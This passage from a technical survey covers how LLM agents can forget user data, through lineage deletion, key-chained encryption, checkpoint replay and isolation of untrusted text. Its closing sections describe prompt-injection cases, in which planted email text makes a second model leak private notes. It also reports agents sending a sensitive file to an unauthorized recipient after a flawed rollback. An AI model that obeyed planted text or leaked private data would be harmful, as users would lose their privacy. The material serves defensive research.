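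The developer has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterward it is always possible to find one wide enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats a margin calculated from the data as only a limit on how large an effect could be, and calls the result inconclusive if that limit is too wide to be useful. The limit is still informative to report. For the second row, a developer could report that any increase in avoidance is probably below 17 points.

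### A protocol for the address session

A developer could use the following protocol to test a product's removal method on invented versions of the clinic session. The results wouldn't show that any particular real user's address had been deleted.

1. **Set the standard.** Decide whether the agent must forget one message or the address itself. Write down the questions, the acceptable leak rate and the margin for changes in behaviour. The example below uses 1% and 10 percentage points.

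2. **Create the sessions.** Invent 450 users with different addresses, and write a control version of each session in which the user gives the railway station as the starting point. Use a simulated clinic search that calculates distances from whatever starting point the agent supplies, so that the control's results follow from its own request. In both versions, let the agent make its plan and save its note.

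3. **Run four agents for each user.** The first keeps the address, and the second has it removed by the product's usual method. The third is the control, with its message about the station removed in the same way. The fourth is another run of the control, which gives the noise floor. Use the same model, settings and server for all of them.

4. **Search what remains.** Look for the address, in several spellings, in the context, notes, files, calendar and planned tool calls. Read a sample of these items for paraphrases and clues such as walking times. Fix the removal method and start again if the address is still there.

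5. **Ask for the address.** Use a fresh copy of the agent for each question, so that one answer can't affect the next. Include an ordinary request for directions home, a direct question, a question about what the user wanted forgotten, and a sentence to complete. Ask when the user should leave on Thursday as well, since the plan contains that time. Repeat the questions in a new session. Save complete replies and tool calls, and put the same questions to the control.

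6. **Offer a choice.** Ask the agent to suggest one of two pharmacies with the same prices and opening hours. One is near the deleted address and the other is across town, but both are equally far from the station and from the clinic the control chose. Reverse their order for half the users.

7. **Compare the actions.** For each agent, record how often it uses each tool and what starting points it supplies. Check whether the agent with the address removed is further from the control than the control's second run is.

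8. **Calculate the results.** Report the highest plausible leak rate, the share of influence left, and the 90% interval for the difference in pharmacy choices. Count each user once.

Suppose none of the 450 agents reveals the address after removal. The highest plausible leak rate is then 0.7%, which meets the standard. Suppose also that the agent suggests the pharmacy near the address 90% of the time when it keeps the address, 51% after removal and 48% in the control. The share of influence left is (51 − 48)/(90 − 48), or about 7%. The interval for the 3-point difference between removal and control runs from −2 to +8 points, so the pharmacy choices also pass. With only 60 users, the same percentages would give an interval from −12 to +18 points, and the developer would need to run more sessions.

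## Deleting everything derived from the text

Searching for the deleted words finds some derived items but misses others, such as the plan to leave home at 9:40. Software can avoid the search by recording what was in the model's context each time the model writes something. These records form a provenance graph, in which each item has links from the items the model saw while writing it. To forget a message, the software follows the links forward from item to item and deletes the message and everything derived from it, which together are called its lineage closure.

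### A door code and its descendants

In an example from Ameur and colleagues, a user named Alice tells her agent a new door code. The table below adds an unrelated message from the same day.

| Record | Text | In the context when the model wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Alice's message: "My new door code is 74200" | – |
| B | Alice's message: "I see the dentist on Friday" | – |
| C | Monday's summary: new door code 74200, dentist on Friday | A, B |
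| D | Fact: "Alice's door code is 74200" | A, B |
| E | Fact: "Alice sees the dentist on Friday" | A, B |
| F | Weekly profile: "Building now has a keypad. Busy on Friday." | C |

If Alice asks the agent to forget A, the software first finds C, D and E, because A was in the context for all three. It then finds F, because C was in the context when the model wrote F. Only B remains. A search for "74200" would have found C and D but missed the profile.

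Record E is an example of over-deletion. The dentist fact contains nothing about the door code, but the links show only that the model had seen the code when it wrote the fact, so the software deletes it. An agent that had never received the code would still know about the dentist. The software can repair some of the damage by having the model rewrite the summary and the dentist fact from B.

### Relevant messages instead of recent ones

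Ohrimenko built a system called DeLLM that applies this method to a chat history. It defines the dependence set of a message m as

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every reply m′ whose context contained m

The definition is recursive, so it also covers replies to replies. How much it covers depends on what the software puts in each context. In the five-message window described earlier, all four replies depend on the user's first message, directly or through earlier replies, so deleting that message would also delete all of them. The same happens in any chat where each context includes the previous exchange, because each reply then depends on the one before it.

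DeLLM avoids this by starting each call afresh and giving the model only the user's new message and up to five earlier messages that resemble it. In Ohrimenko's example, the context for reply 6 contains only message 5. Deleting the first message then removes replies 2, 4 and 8 but leaves reply 6. DeLLM also doesn't save the deletion request, so it can't become another copy of the fact.

Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on the two sets of facts described earlier, about invented people and fictional authors. The table shows how often the model correctly answered questions about the deleted facts.

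| Facts and model | Before deletion | After deletion | Model with no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, gpt-4.1-nano | 100% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Invented people, gpt-5-nano | 100% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Fictional authors, gpt-4.1-nano | 95% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Fictional authors, gpt-5-nano | 92.5% | 37.5% | 35% |

The last column serves as a never-exposed control, and DeLLM was never more than 2.5 percentage points above it. The figures for the authors look bad only because a model can often guess the answers. Accuracy on facts not marked for deletion did not fall in any of the four tests. For the authors it rose by 6 to 9 points, perhaps because fewer similar facts were competing for a place in the context.

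Choosing five messages itself affects usefulness. On long conversations between people, DeLLM answered 79% of questions correctly with gpt-4.1-nano and 69% with gpt-5-nano, while the same models given the whole conversation scored 84% and 76%. On the questions about authors, DeLLM did better than the whole history. All of these questions make sense by themselves, though. A user who writes "the second one, please" is referring to the previous message, and a search for similar text may well miss it.

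Deleting by similarity alone worked much less well. When the software deleted every message with a similarity score above 0.2, the model still answered 9% of questions about deleted facts and 86% of those about other facts. Matching DeLLM's deletion rate required lowering the threshold to 0.1, which reduced accuracy on the other facts to 25.8%. This comparison is a little unfair to similarity search because the two systems differed in more than how they deleted. In the similarity tests, the model always received the whole remaining history.

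DeLLM's graph records how replies depend on messages, but not how the user's messages relate to each other. If the user says "I live in Paris" and later "I usually run next to the Seine", deleting the first message leaves the second, from which Paris can still be inferred. Ohrimenko suggests showing the user everything the system is about to remove, with the reason for each item. This would at least give the user a chance to add the message about the river to the list.

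### Why the closure is enough, and when it isn't

Ameur and colleagues prove that deleting the closure removes a message's influence under certain assumptions. They treat the model as a function

d = W(context, θ, ω)

where d is what the model writes, θ is its weights and ω is the random choices it makes. They assume that the sources (messages, documents and tool results that the agent receives) are independent of one another, and that the software records everything in the context as a parent of d. Their lemma states that whatever lies outside the closure of a source s then depends only on the other sources, the weights and chance, and so carries no information about s.

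The proof goes through the items in order of appearance. A source other than s is independent of s by assumption. An item that the model wrote outside the closure can't have a parent inside it, or it would be in the closure too. All its parents are therefore earlier items already shown to be independent of s, and the item is a function of them, so it is independent of s as well. This is the short argument from the start of the discussion of influence, with a record of every context to make its fourth premise true.

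The lemma doesn't cover what the weights already contain, copies that left the system before the request, or facts that another source repeats.

The assumption that sources are independent is also a strong one for an agent with tools. In the clinic session, the list of clinics came from a search that the agent wrote using the user's address. Linera, the system that Ameur and colleagues built on this lemma, classes a tool result as a source, which has no parents. Applied literally, this rule would delete the search request and the plan along with the address but leave the list of distances. A developer could fix this by recording each request as a parent of its result. Ohrimenko leaves tool responses to future work. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for removing private information from agents, points out that an agent can also recover forgotten information through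 a new tool call. The user's later messages can break the assumption too, as with the remark about seeing the clinic from the window.

### Destroying one key to make every descendant unreadable

Finding every record derived from the text is of limited use if old copies remain on the disk. Linera therefore encrypts every record and makes each derived record's key depend on its parents' keys.

1. The store holds one master secret, from which it can compute a different secret number for each record.
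2. For a message from the user, that number is the encryption key.
3. For a derived record, the store mixes the parents' keys with the record's own number. In the door-code example, the key to the summary C is H(key of A, key of B, number of C), where H is a function that nobody can work backwards. The key to the profile F requires the key to C.
4. To forget A, the store changes the master secret so that it can no longer produce A's number but can still produce all the others. Without the key to A, nobody can compute the keys to C, D or E, and without the key to C, nobody can compute the key to F.

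The fourth step is possible because the numbers are at the bottom of a tree. With four records, a top seed produces a left and a right seed. The left seed produces the numbers for A and B, and the right seed produces those for C and D. To delete A, the store saves B's number and the right seed, then erases the top seed, the left seed and A's number. It can still compute the numbers for C and D, but it can't recover A's number because the function that produces the seeds can't be reversed. Linera's tree has 32 levels, and each deletion adds about a kilobyte at most to the master secret.

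This works without locating the descendants, so it also covers encrypted copies in backups that the operator can't rewrite. But an old copy of the master secret would unlock everything again, so a company that backs up its keys along with its data would lose the guarantee. The links between records also stay unencrypted, so someone who steals the store can see how many descendants a deleted record had, but not what they contained.

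### What a thief could recover

Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as a door code and the name of a building manager, in ten long conversations. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the memories from whole sessions in one run and from four messages at a time in another. The researchers then had each system forget the 71 messages and searched for the secrets with access to every file and all the current keys.

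| How the system deleted | Recovered, whole sessions | Recovered, four messages |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the record from the database | 70 | 70 |
| Destroyed a separate key for each deleted message | 67 | 69 |
| Linera, with guessed parents | 13 | 0 |
| Linera, with everything in the context as a parent | 0 | 0 |

A secret counts as recovered even if a surviving memory gives only its topic, such as the fact that Alice has a door code. In the run with whole sessions, a derived memory still contained the exact secret for 60 of the 71, and all 13 recoveries in the third row gave only the topic. Zero recoveries out of 71 would by itself show only that the true rate is probably below about 4%, but the researchers also prove that a thief can't read the encrypted closure.

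The first row includes text that nobody would see by using the agent. In a smaller run with 35 secrets, all 35 deleted messages were still in parts of the database file that the software had marked as free but not overwritten. The search index had also marked embeddings as deleted without erasing them. For 26 of the 35 secrets, these or other stored embeddings were enough to pick out the true sentence from 99 similar ones. Separate keys made both kinds of leftover unreadable but did not affect the copies the model had written.

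When the memory system Mem0 deletes a memory, it writes the memory's old text into a history database. In a run with 60 user messages, Mem0 deleted 20 memories on request, but its history file still contained six secrets. The researchers did not examine backups, though their proof covers them because it assumes the thief has every encrypted file the system has ever written.

Linera protects stored records only. It doesn't remove a message from a session that is still running, or from the computer's working memory at the moment of deletion.

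### How much disappears with the message

A derived item survives a round of forgetting only if none of its sources is forgotten. If the user forgets a random share p of all messages, an item written from f of them survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

When p, the chance that any one source is deleted, is 1%, an item with 4 sources has about a 4% chance of being deleted, and one with 100 sources has a 63% chance. The number of sources grows quickly because it includes the sources of any earlier summary the model read. In Ameur and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote memories from each session and only the three most similar earlier memories, yet each memory had an average of 181.5 source messages.

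| | Whole sessions | Four messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of source messages per memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Memories lost after forgetting 1% of messages | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Memories lost after forgetting 10% | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| Answer score before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after forgetting 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| The same, after rewriting the lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |

The answer score measures how many words the agent's answers share with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100, and covers only questions whose evidence survived. Putting the average of 181.5 into the formula gives a loss of 84%, more than the 73% in the table. Most of the difference comes from using the average, because some memories have few sources and survive far more often. When the researchers applied the formula to each memory and averaged the results, the predicted loss was 77.2%.

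Real requests aren't random either. A user who deletes ten messages about one illness will probably affect the same few summaries each time, which erases less than deleting ten scattered messages. Still, in the smaller run, forgetting a single message erased an average of 58 of the roughly 190 memories in a conversation.

The first remedy is to use smaller contexts. Writing memories from four messages at a time, without feeding in earlier memories, cut the loss from 73.0% to 3.8% and improved the answers. I expect that improvement to be smaller with a strong model, since the model here had only 7 billion parameters and probably lost details when it summarized long sessions. A model that sees only four messages also can't write a memory that connects something from March with something from June. With the smaller contexts, the model copied more secrets word for word (68 of the 71, compared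 with 60), so the system still needs to track what it derived from each message.

The second remedy is rewriting, in which the software has the model summarize the surviving messages and memories again. This brings the store closer to what an agent that never saw the deleted text would have written. After the user deleted 1% of messages, the model had to rewrite the summaries of 169 sessions, which took 19 minutes, or those of 57 short windows. The answer score returned to its earlier level in both cases.

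Existing products would need one of these remedies. When Ameur and colleagues connected Linera to Mem0, forgetting the messages with secrets left only 3 of 130 memories, because Mem0 includes the last ten messages in its model's input each time. Ohrimenko avoided the same unbroken chain of dependencies by leaving recent messages out.

Some items can't be rewritten at all, such as a walking route whose starting point has been deleted. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first takes the whole closure out of use, then rebuilds what it can and restores only items that pass a check. After deletions, it restored 22.4% of the items it considered for rebuilding in one set of tasks and 5.1% in another. Trying to rebuild everything possible raised these figures only to 24.6% and 5.5%. Many of the items were stored results and final answers that needed the deleted record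 as an input.

### Recording everything or guessing what mattered

The software would delete fewer records unnecessarily if it could identify which parts of the context the model had used. Ameur and colleagues estimated this by counting as parents only the three items in the context that most resembled the new memory. In the run with 35 secrets, this erased 56 records instead of 526, but it left the topics of three secrets readable because it missed a message that the model had included in a longer summary.

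A better guess at the links can work very well when the goal is to correct facts rather than delete them. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026), an agent received 24 facts about invented companies, six of them wrong, and stored yes-or-no conclusions drawn from these facts. The software later corrected each wrong fact and recomputed every conclusion that the graph linked to it. When a second model chose which memories supported each conclusion, its links covered only about half of the true descendants in the longest chains, but still reached 95 to 100% of the conclusions that needed correcting. The same number of random links, with the same overall accuracy, reached about two thirds.

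The guesses worked because the support the second model picked was nearly always enough on its own to establish the conclusion. Suppose the agent has stored the conclusion that Alice can get into her building tonight, and either her spare key or her door code would be enough. If the graph links the conclusion only to the key, the conclusion stays when Alice deletes the code. This is correct because an agent that had never received the code would reach the same conclusion from the key.

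This doesn't apply to summaries. "Alice can get in with her key or with 74200" is true for the same reason, and a graph that links it only to the key would leave the code in memory. Chae and colleagues tested only yes-or-no conclusions, which can't contain a stray detail, and left free-form summaries to future work. Guessing also uses a lot of tokens. One of their two guessing models used about 100,000 tokens per session and saved at most about 2,500 tokens of repair work, whereas recording everything requires only a copy of a prompt that the software already has.

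Another way to delete less is to keep any item that still has a source. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as removing the whole closure, but its procedure removes a shared item only when the number of items that depend on it reaches zero. This is reasonable for an entry such as "Alice", which hundreds of messages support, but risky for Monday's summary, which would be kept with the door code in it because the dentist message still supports the summary.

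Wang and colleagues also retrain the model so that its answers to questions about the forgotten data become close to random, in case the weights contain the data too. After they cleaned up the memory, the model's accuracy on forgotten medical exam questions fell from 78% to 14% on one set and from 84% to 30% on another, while its accuracy on retained questions barely changed. They compare their method with a memory rebuilt from only the retained records, which would be a good control. However, their method's scores in that comparison are identical to those they report elsewhere for a deletion ten times as large, so at least one set of scores is probably a mistake.

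For private information, recording everything is the only one of these rules backed by a proof. A developer could still use the guesses to decide which deleted items to rewrite first.

### When the record has gaps

All of this depends on complete links. When the records were complete, Zhao and colleagues' method left none of the affected items in use, while six existing memory systems that don't follow links left 70 to 94% in use. That result follows from how the deletion works, and so does the zero recovery that Saleh and colleagues found after deleting whole closures. Removing some links at random was a more useful test.

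| Links missing | Affected items still in use after deletion |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

A missing link does so much damage because a deletion that follows the links misses everything beyond it. These figures are close to what you'd get if a single chain of 19 links connected each affected item to the deleted record, since 1 − 0.99¹⁹ is 17% and 1 − 0.95¹⁹ is 62%. Real graphs are less regular, and recording everything in the context often gives an item several routes back to the same source, so one missing link may matter less. Encryption doesn't make up for a missing link. If Linera has no link from the door code to a summary, the summary's key doesn't depend on the code's key, and the summary stays readable.

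Ordinary use can leave gaps in the record, such as when a tool reads the memory files without using the software that keeps the record, or when one agent passes a note to another. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* describes whether memory systems can reliably pass deletions on to derived items as an open question. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting items of unknown origin separately, and treating copies that the operator knows about but can't reach as untested. A cautious system could assume that the model had seen everything stored before an item of unknown origin. It would then delete far too much, but it could have the model rewrite the lost items with a complete record.

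## Replaying the session without the text, and keeping it out

Deleting everything derived from a message leaves gaps where an agent that never saw the message would have written something. Replay avoids these gaps by returning the agent to its state just before the message arrived and running the later steps again without the message. A developer can also keep sensitive text out of the agent's context from the start, so there is less to undo.

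### How replay works

While the agent works, the system that Yao and colleagues built keeps a provenance graph, a log of every input from outside and a list of checkpoints it can return to. To forget a text z, it takes these steps:

1. Find where z came from and the step τ at which it first entered the context.
2. Restore the agent's state at the latest checkpoint before τ.
3. Feed in the later inputs again in order, with z removed, and let the model write new replies, plans and summaries.

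To restore the state, the system discards the key-value cache entries for every token after the checkpoint. This is safe, unlike cutting z out of the middle, because the model computed the remaining entries before z arrived. The system also restores a saved copy of the agent's environment. During the rerun, it can reuse recorded results from harmless tools, but it only simulates calls with real consequences, so that those consequences don't happen twice.

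Some applications go back to an earlier point without cropping the cache. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, studied agents that explore an option, reject it and delete it from the transcript, but keep using the same cache. The rejected text named an unauthorized recipient for a sensitive file. In 25 of 63 cases across seven models, the agent sent the file to that recipient, although the new input no longer contained the name. The rollback function in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, had the same problem in 25 of 45 cases. Cropping the cache fixed the problem in every case they tried. Servers that reuse cached results only for text in the new request aren't affected.

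### Why the earlier steps can stay and the later ones can't

The agent's state after each step depends on its previous state and the new input, Rₜ = F(Rₜ₋₁, oₜ). The real run and the never-exposed run start in the same state and receive the same inputs before step τ, so their states are identical through step τ − 1. The agent has therefore already computed the never-exposed run up to that point.

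From step τ onwards, every step starts from a state that z has affected, so the provenance graph contains a path from z to everything the agent writes. Suppose the user asks at step 95 what 15% of 80 is. The answer, 12, almost certainly doesn't depend on the user's address. To certify that, the software would have to show which parts of the context the model used, but the graph records only which parts were present. Yao and colleagues prove that without this information, only what the agent produced before τ can be certified as unaffected by z.

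Correcting the later state directly is also difficult. Ramesh (2026), in *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention*, saved the change that one record made to a model's internal state, carried it forward through the later text and subtracted it at the end. After 4,096 more tokens, the corrected model typically still differed by 4.4% from one that had never processed the record, compared with 4.5% without the correction. The record had also changed how the model processed everything after it, and the saved change didn't include that.

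Replay starts from the state at τ − 1, which both runs share, and applies the same function to the same inputs as the never-exposed run. By the step-by-step argument above, it must end in the never-exposed state. This theorem has three assumptions:

- The model's random choices are fixed.
- The later inputs are the ones the never-exposed agent would have received.
- The agent has taken no outside action that a saved copy of its environment can't reverse.

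### What replay costs

Replay runs every step from τ to the last step T, which is T − τ + 1 steps. If the text arrived at step 90 of 100, replay takes 11 steps instead of 100. If checkpoints were saved only every ten steps, replay would start from the latest one before step 90, at step 80, and would take 20 steps to produce an equally exact result.

Yao and colleagues also prove that no exact method can always use fewer steps if the software can only look up stored states or run the agent forward. In the worst case, z changed every state from τ onwards, so the last stored state that matches the never-exposed run is the one at τ − 1. Each run of F advances the agent by one step, so reaching T from there takes T − (τ − 1) steps.

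In the clinic session, the address arrives in the first message, so τ = 1 and replay is a complete restart. Agents often need personal details at the beginning of a task, so replay may save little over a restart for the information users want forgotten. It saves more when the text to remove is, for example, an instruction planted on a web page that the agent opens late in a session.

### How well it worked

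Replay left no leaks in the 280 main episodes or under any of the six questions in the smaller audit. In the provider experiment, the agent avoided the provider in 32% of choices, the same as the control. Several other methods also left no leaks in the main episodes, but they differed in cost and in how far the agent's tool calls were from the control's:

| Method | Tokens recomputed | Distance from control |
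|---|---|---|
| Delete the text and everything derived from it | 36 | 0.22 |
| Delete matching text and rebuild the session | 220 | 0.39 |
| Restart without the text | 1,235 | 0.00 |
| Restart, but reuse the cache for the unchanged beginning | 202 | 0.00 |
| Replay | 133 | 0.00 |

The researchers also sampled the model's words with some randomness, using the same random seeds for replay and the restart. The outputs matched token for token in all 450 draws. Sessions rebuilt after a text search matched in only 1%.

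Replay uses about a ninth as many tokens as a complete restart, but most of that saving comes from ordinary caching. A restart with a cache uses 202 tokens, compared with 133 for replay. Replay uses fewer because the system knows which later turns don't depend on the target and can process them again without having the model rewrite them. Half of the later turns were of this kind, and the researchers' software could identify them perfectly. When every later turn depends on the target, the two methods use the same number of tokens.

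The perfect match mainly shows that the software does what the theorem requires. The theorem guarantees a match when its assumptions hold, and the researchers scripted the episodes to satisfy them. The sessions were also short, with only 12 turns after the target.

It also relied on perfect provenance records. Gaps in those records should do less damage in replay than when software deletes items by following links, because replay regenerates everything after τ, linked or not. But the software still has to find every input that contains z, including the first. If the user mentioned the address in other words at step 40 and replay started at step 90, the earlier mention would remain.

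Ramesh separately tested returning to an earlier state on Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model. Most of its layers condense the conversation into a running state of fixed size, so software can't just crop the cache and must save copies of the state. In all 80 conversations, replay produced exactly the state the model would have reached if it had never seen the removed text. In one conversation of 128 records, replay took almost no time when the newest record was removed and 6.70 seconds when the oldest was, compared with 6.77 seconds for starting again. Saving a copy after every record took 5.22 gigabytes. Saving one only after every sixteenth record took 0.36 gigabytes and raised the average replay time from 3.49 to an estimated 3.89 seconds.

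### When the rerun makes different random choices

A model on an ordinary server can produce different output for the same input even when the random seed is fixed. The server processes several users' requests together, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a different mix of requests can change how it carries out the arithmetic. The resulting small numerical differences can lead to a different token.

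Servers can use calculations that don't depend on the mix of requests, but these are slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, and *CoRun* (2026) found that the amount of text a server could produce fell by up to 74%. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), requiring repeatable results for one of eleven requests cut the output for the whole group by 56%.

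A developer who only wants the agent to forget z probably does not need to repeat the session exactly. A rerun with different random choices still never reads z, so it shows one way an agent that never saw z might have behaved. However, the developer can no longer verify forgetting by comparing two states directly, and has to compare behaviour over many runs instead.

### When the user has already replied

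The assumption about later inputs fails more often. Suppose the agent recommends the Harbour Street clinic, and the user replies, "That one's fine, but make it Friday." The user then asks the agent to forget their home address. In the replay, the agent doesn't know where the user lives, so it asks. The next recorded input is that same reply, which doesn't answer the question and refers to a clinic the agent hasn't suggested.

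The software could pause the replay at the first user message that follows a changed reply, show the user the new reply and let them respond. This could be tedious in a long conversation, but reusing the old messages would muddle the session and might bring back choices that depended on the address.

Ramesh's version of replay recomputes the model's internal state from the recorded conversation, including the agent's old messages. Any later message that repeats the deleted information is therefore fed back into that state. In the clinic session, this would restore the plan and the save request that quotes 14 Alder Row. For an agent, replay therefore has to include generating the later messages again.

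### When the agent has already sent an email

Suppose the agent has emailed the Harbour Street clinic to book the appointment and included the address. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A private calendar entry can meet all three. The email fails the last one because the clinic has received it, and deleting it from the user's sent folder doesn't change that.

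This limits replay for many tools. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 agent tools and found that 203 do more than read data. They put 115 of those 203 in the least reversible class. These ratings are drafts, and when one of the two researchers checked a sample of 148 with AI help, only 75 stayed the same. But 67 moved towards less reversible and only six towards more.

Restoring an agent to an earlier point can also make it repeat actions it has already taken. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a payment, then crashed the agent and restored it to a point before the payment. It paid again in all 10 trials, compared with none of 10 without the restore. The simulated bank could recognize a repeated request by its reference number, but the restored agent made up a new number. None of the 12 agent frameworks they surveyed guarantees that a tool call takes effect only once.

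Yao and colleagues' system avoids this by simulating such calls during replay. But without the address, the agent might choose another clinic. If the software then sends the new booking, the user has two appointments. If it tells the agent about the first booking, the agent learns of a choice that the address determined. It is probably better to handle the old booking outside the agent, by showing it to the user and offering to cancel it and ask the clinic to delete the email.

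That requires a log that connects each outside action to the text behind it, as *Always-On Agents* recommends. Few systems are close to this, and only 27 of the 435 works in that survey offer any way to roll back. *Cordon* (2026) describes another option: the software holds outside actions until it has checked them, so an unsent email is easy to cancel.

### Letting a separate model read the text

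An agent has much less to undo if it never reads the text. In one common design, the main model plans and calls tools without reading sensitive or untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads that text instead. The software stores the text and gives the main model a placeholder for it. In the clinic session, the main model would request a search starting from HOME, and the software would replace HOME with 14 Alder Row just before sending the request.

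When the main model needs information about the text, it sends a question to the second model. The web agent in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) accepts only answers that are a yes or no, a number, a date or an option from a fixed list. The second model can write out its reasoning, but the software doesn't pass it to the main model.

These restrictions matter because free text can carry anything. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), text planted in an email makes the second model copy private notes into its answer, which the agent then sends. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a safer case, where the second model only decides whether a file is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is then wrongly marked as an invoice.

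### What a restricted answer can still carry

*Trident* (2026) measures this in bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among k options carries at most log₂ k. The software stops answering once the total reaches a budget β. It has a second budget, σ, for other signals that the text can cause, such as a failed query. With everything else fixed, the untrusted text can then lead the agent to at most

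2^(β + σ)

different courses of action. If both budgets are zero, the text can't change what the agent does at all.

An answer naming which of three clinics is nearest to the user's home carries about 1.6 bits, but it gives the main model the user's rough location, which the model can act on. Fifteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish 32,768 possibilities, enough to single out one home in a town of 20,000. If an answer can be a number, it can be the house number. Some secrets, such as whether someone has a particular illness, take only one bit.

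An agent can also leak an answer without sending it. If the agent emails the clinic only when the answer is yes, the clinic can infer the answer from whether an email arrives. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a similar case, in which a program sends 1 or 0 depending on a private answer.

So restricted answers limit the text's influence but don't eliminate it. They also make forgetting easier, because the software can delete the stored text and replay the session from the first answer about it.

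### Labelling data to control where it goes

Information-flow control attaches labels to data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the labels record who may read each piece of data and whether it comes from a trusted source. Whatever the model writes takes on the strictest labels of anything in its context. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against fixed rules and might, for example, block an email that would send private data to an outsider.

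Labels are hard to contain. Once the agent reads one private document, everything it writes afterwards is labelled private. Lineage deletion removes too much for a similar reason when everything in the context is recorded. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this spread for groups of agents with different connections and tools. Some arrangements slowed the spread, but none prevented it.

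This can reduce how many tasks an agent completes. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tested an agent that plans all its steps before reading any tool results and keeps labels on what it saves for later sessions. The labels reduced successful attacks to zero on single requests and 0.2% on series of related requests, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0% and from 62.5% to 35.3%, respectively. Most of the loss came from plans that used untrusted tool results in sensitive actions. The rules forbid this, but many ordinary tasks require it, such as booking a clinic through contact details from its website.

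Combining labels with hidden text works better. Costa and colleagues' agent keeps some tool results behind placeholders so that their labels don't spread. With the rules enforced, it stopped every attack in the benchmark and completed more tasks than a basic agent, 8% more with GPT-4o and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. With the rules off, it completed 6.3% fewer than the basic agent because of the hiding. Under attack, *Trident* completed 54 to 74% of a harder set of tasks, in which the agent can't plan without learning what instructions the untrusted text contains.

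These tests measured resistance to attackers rather than forgetting. When Yao and colleagues tested flow control as a way to make an agent forget, the agent still leaked the target through free text. Adding replay reduced the leaks to zero. Their version of flow control left the target in the agent's context, so the leaks aren't evidence against designs that hide the text.

All of these designs would need changes to protect the address in the clinic session, because they treat the user's own messages as trusted and let the main model read them. A developer would have to detect the address and replace it with a placeholder before the first model call. The distances in the clinic search would also have to be replaced with placeholders.
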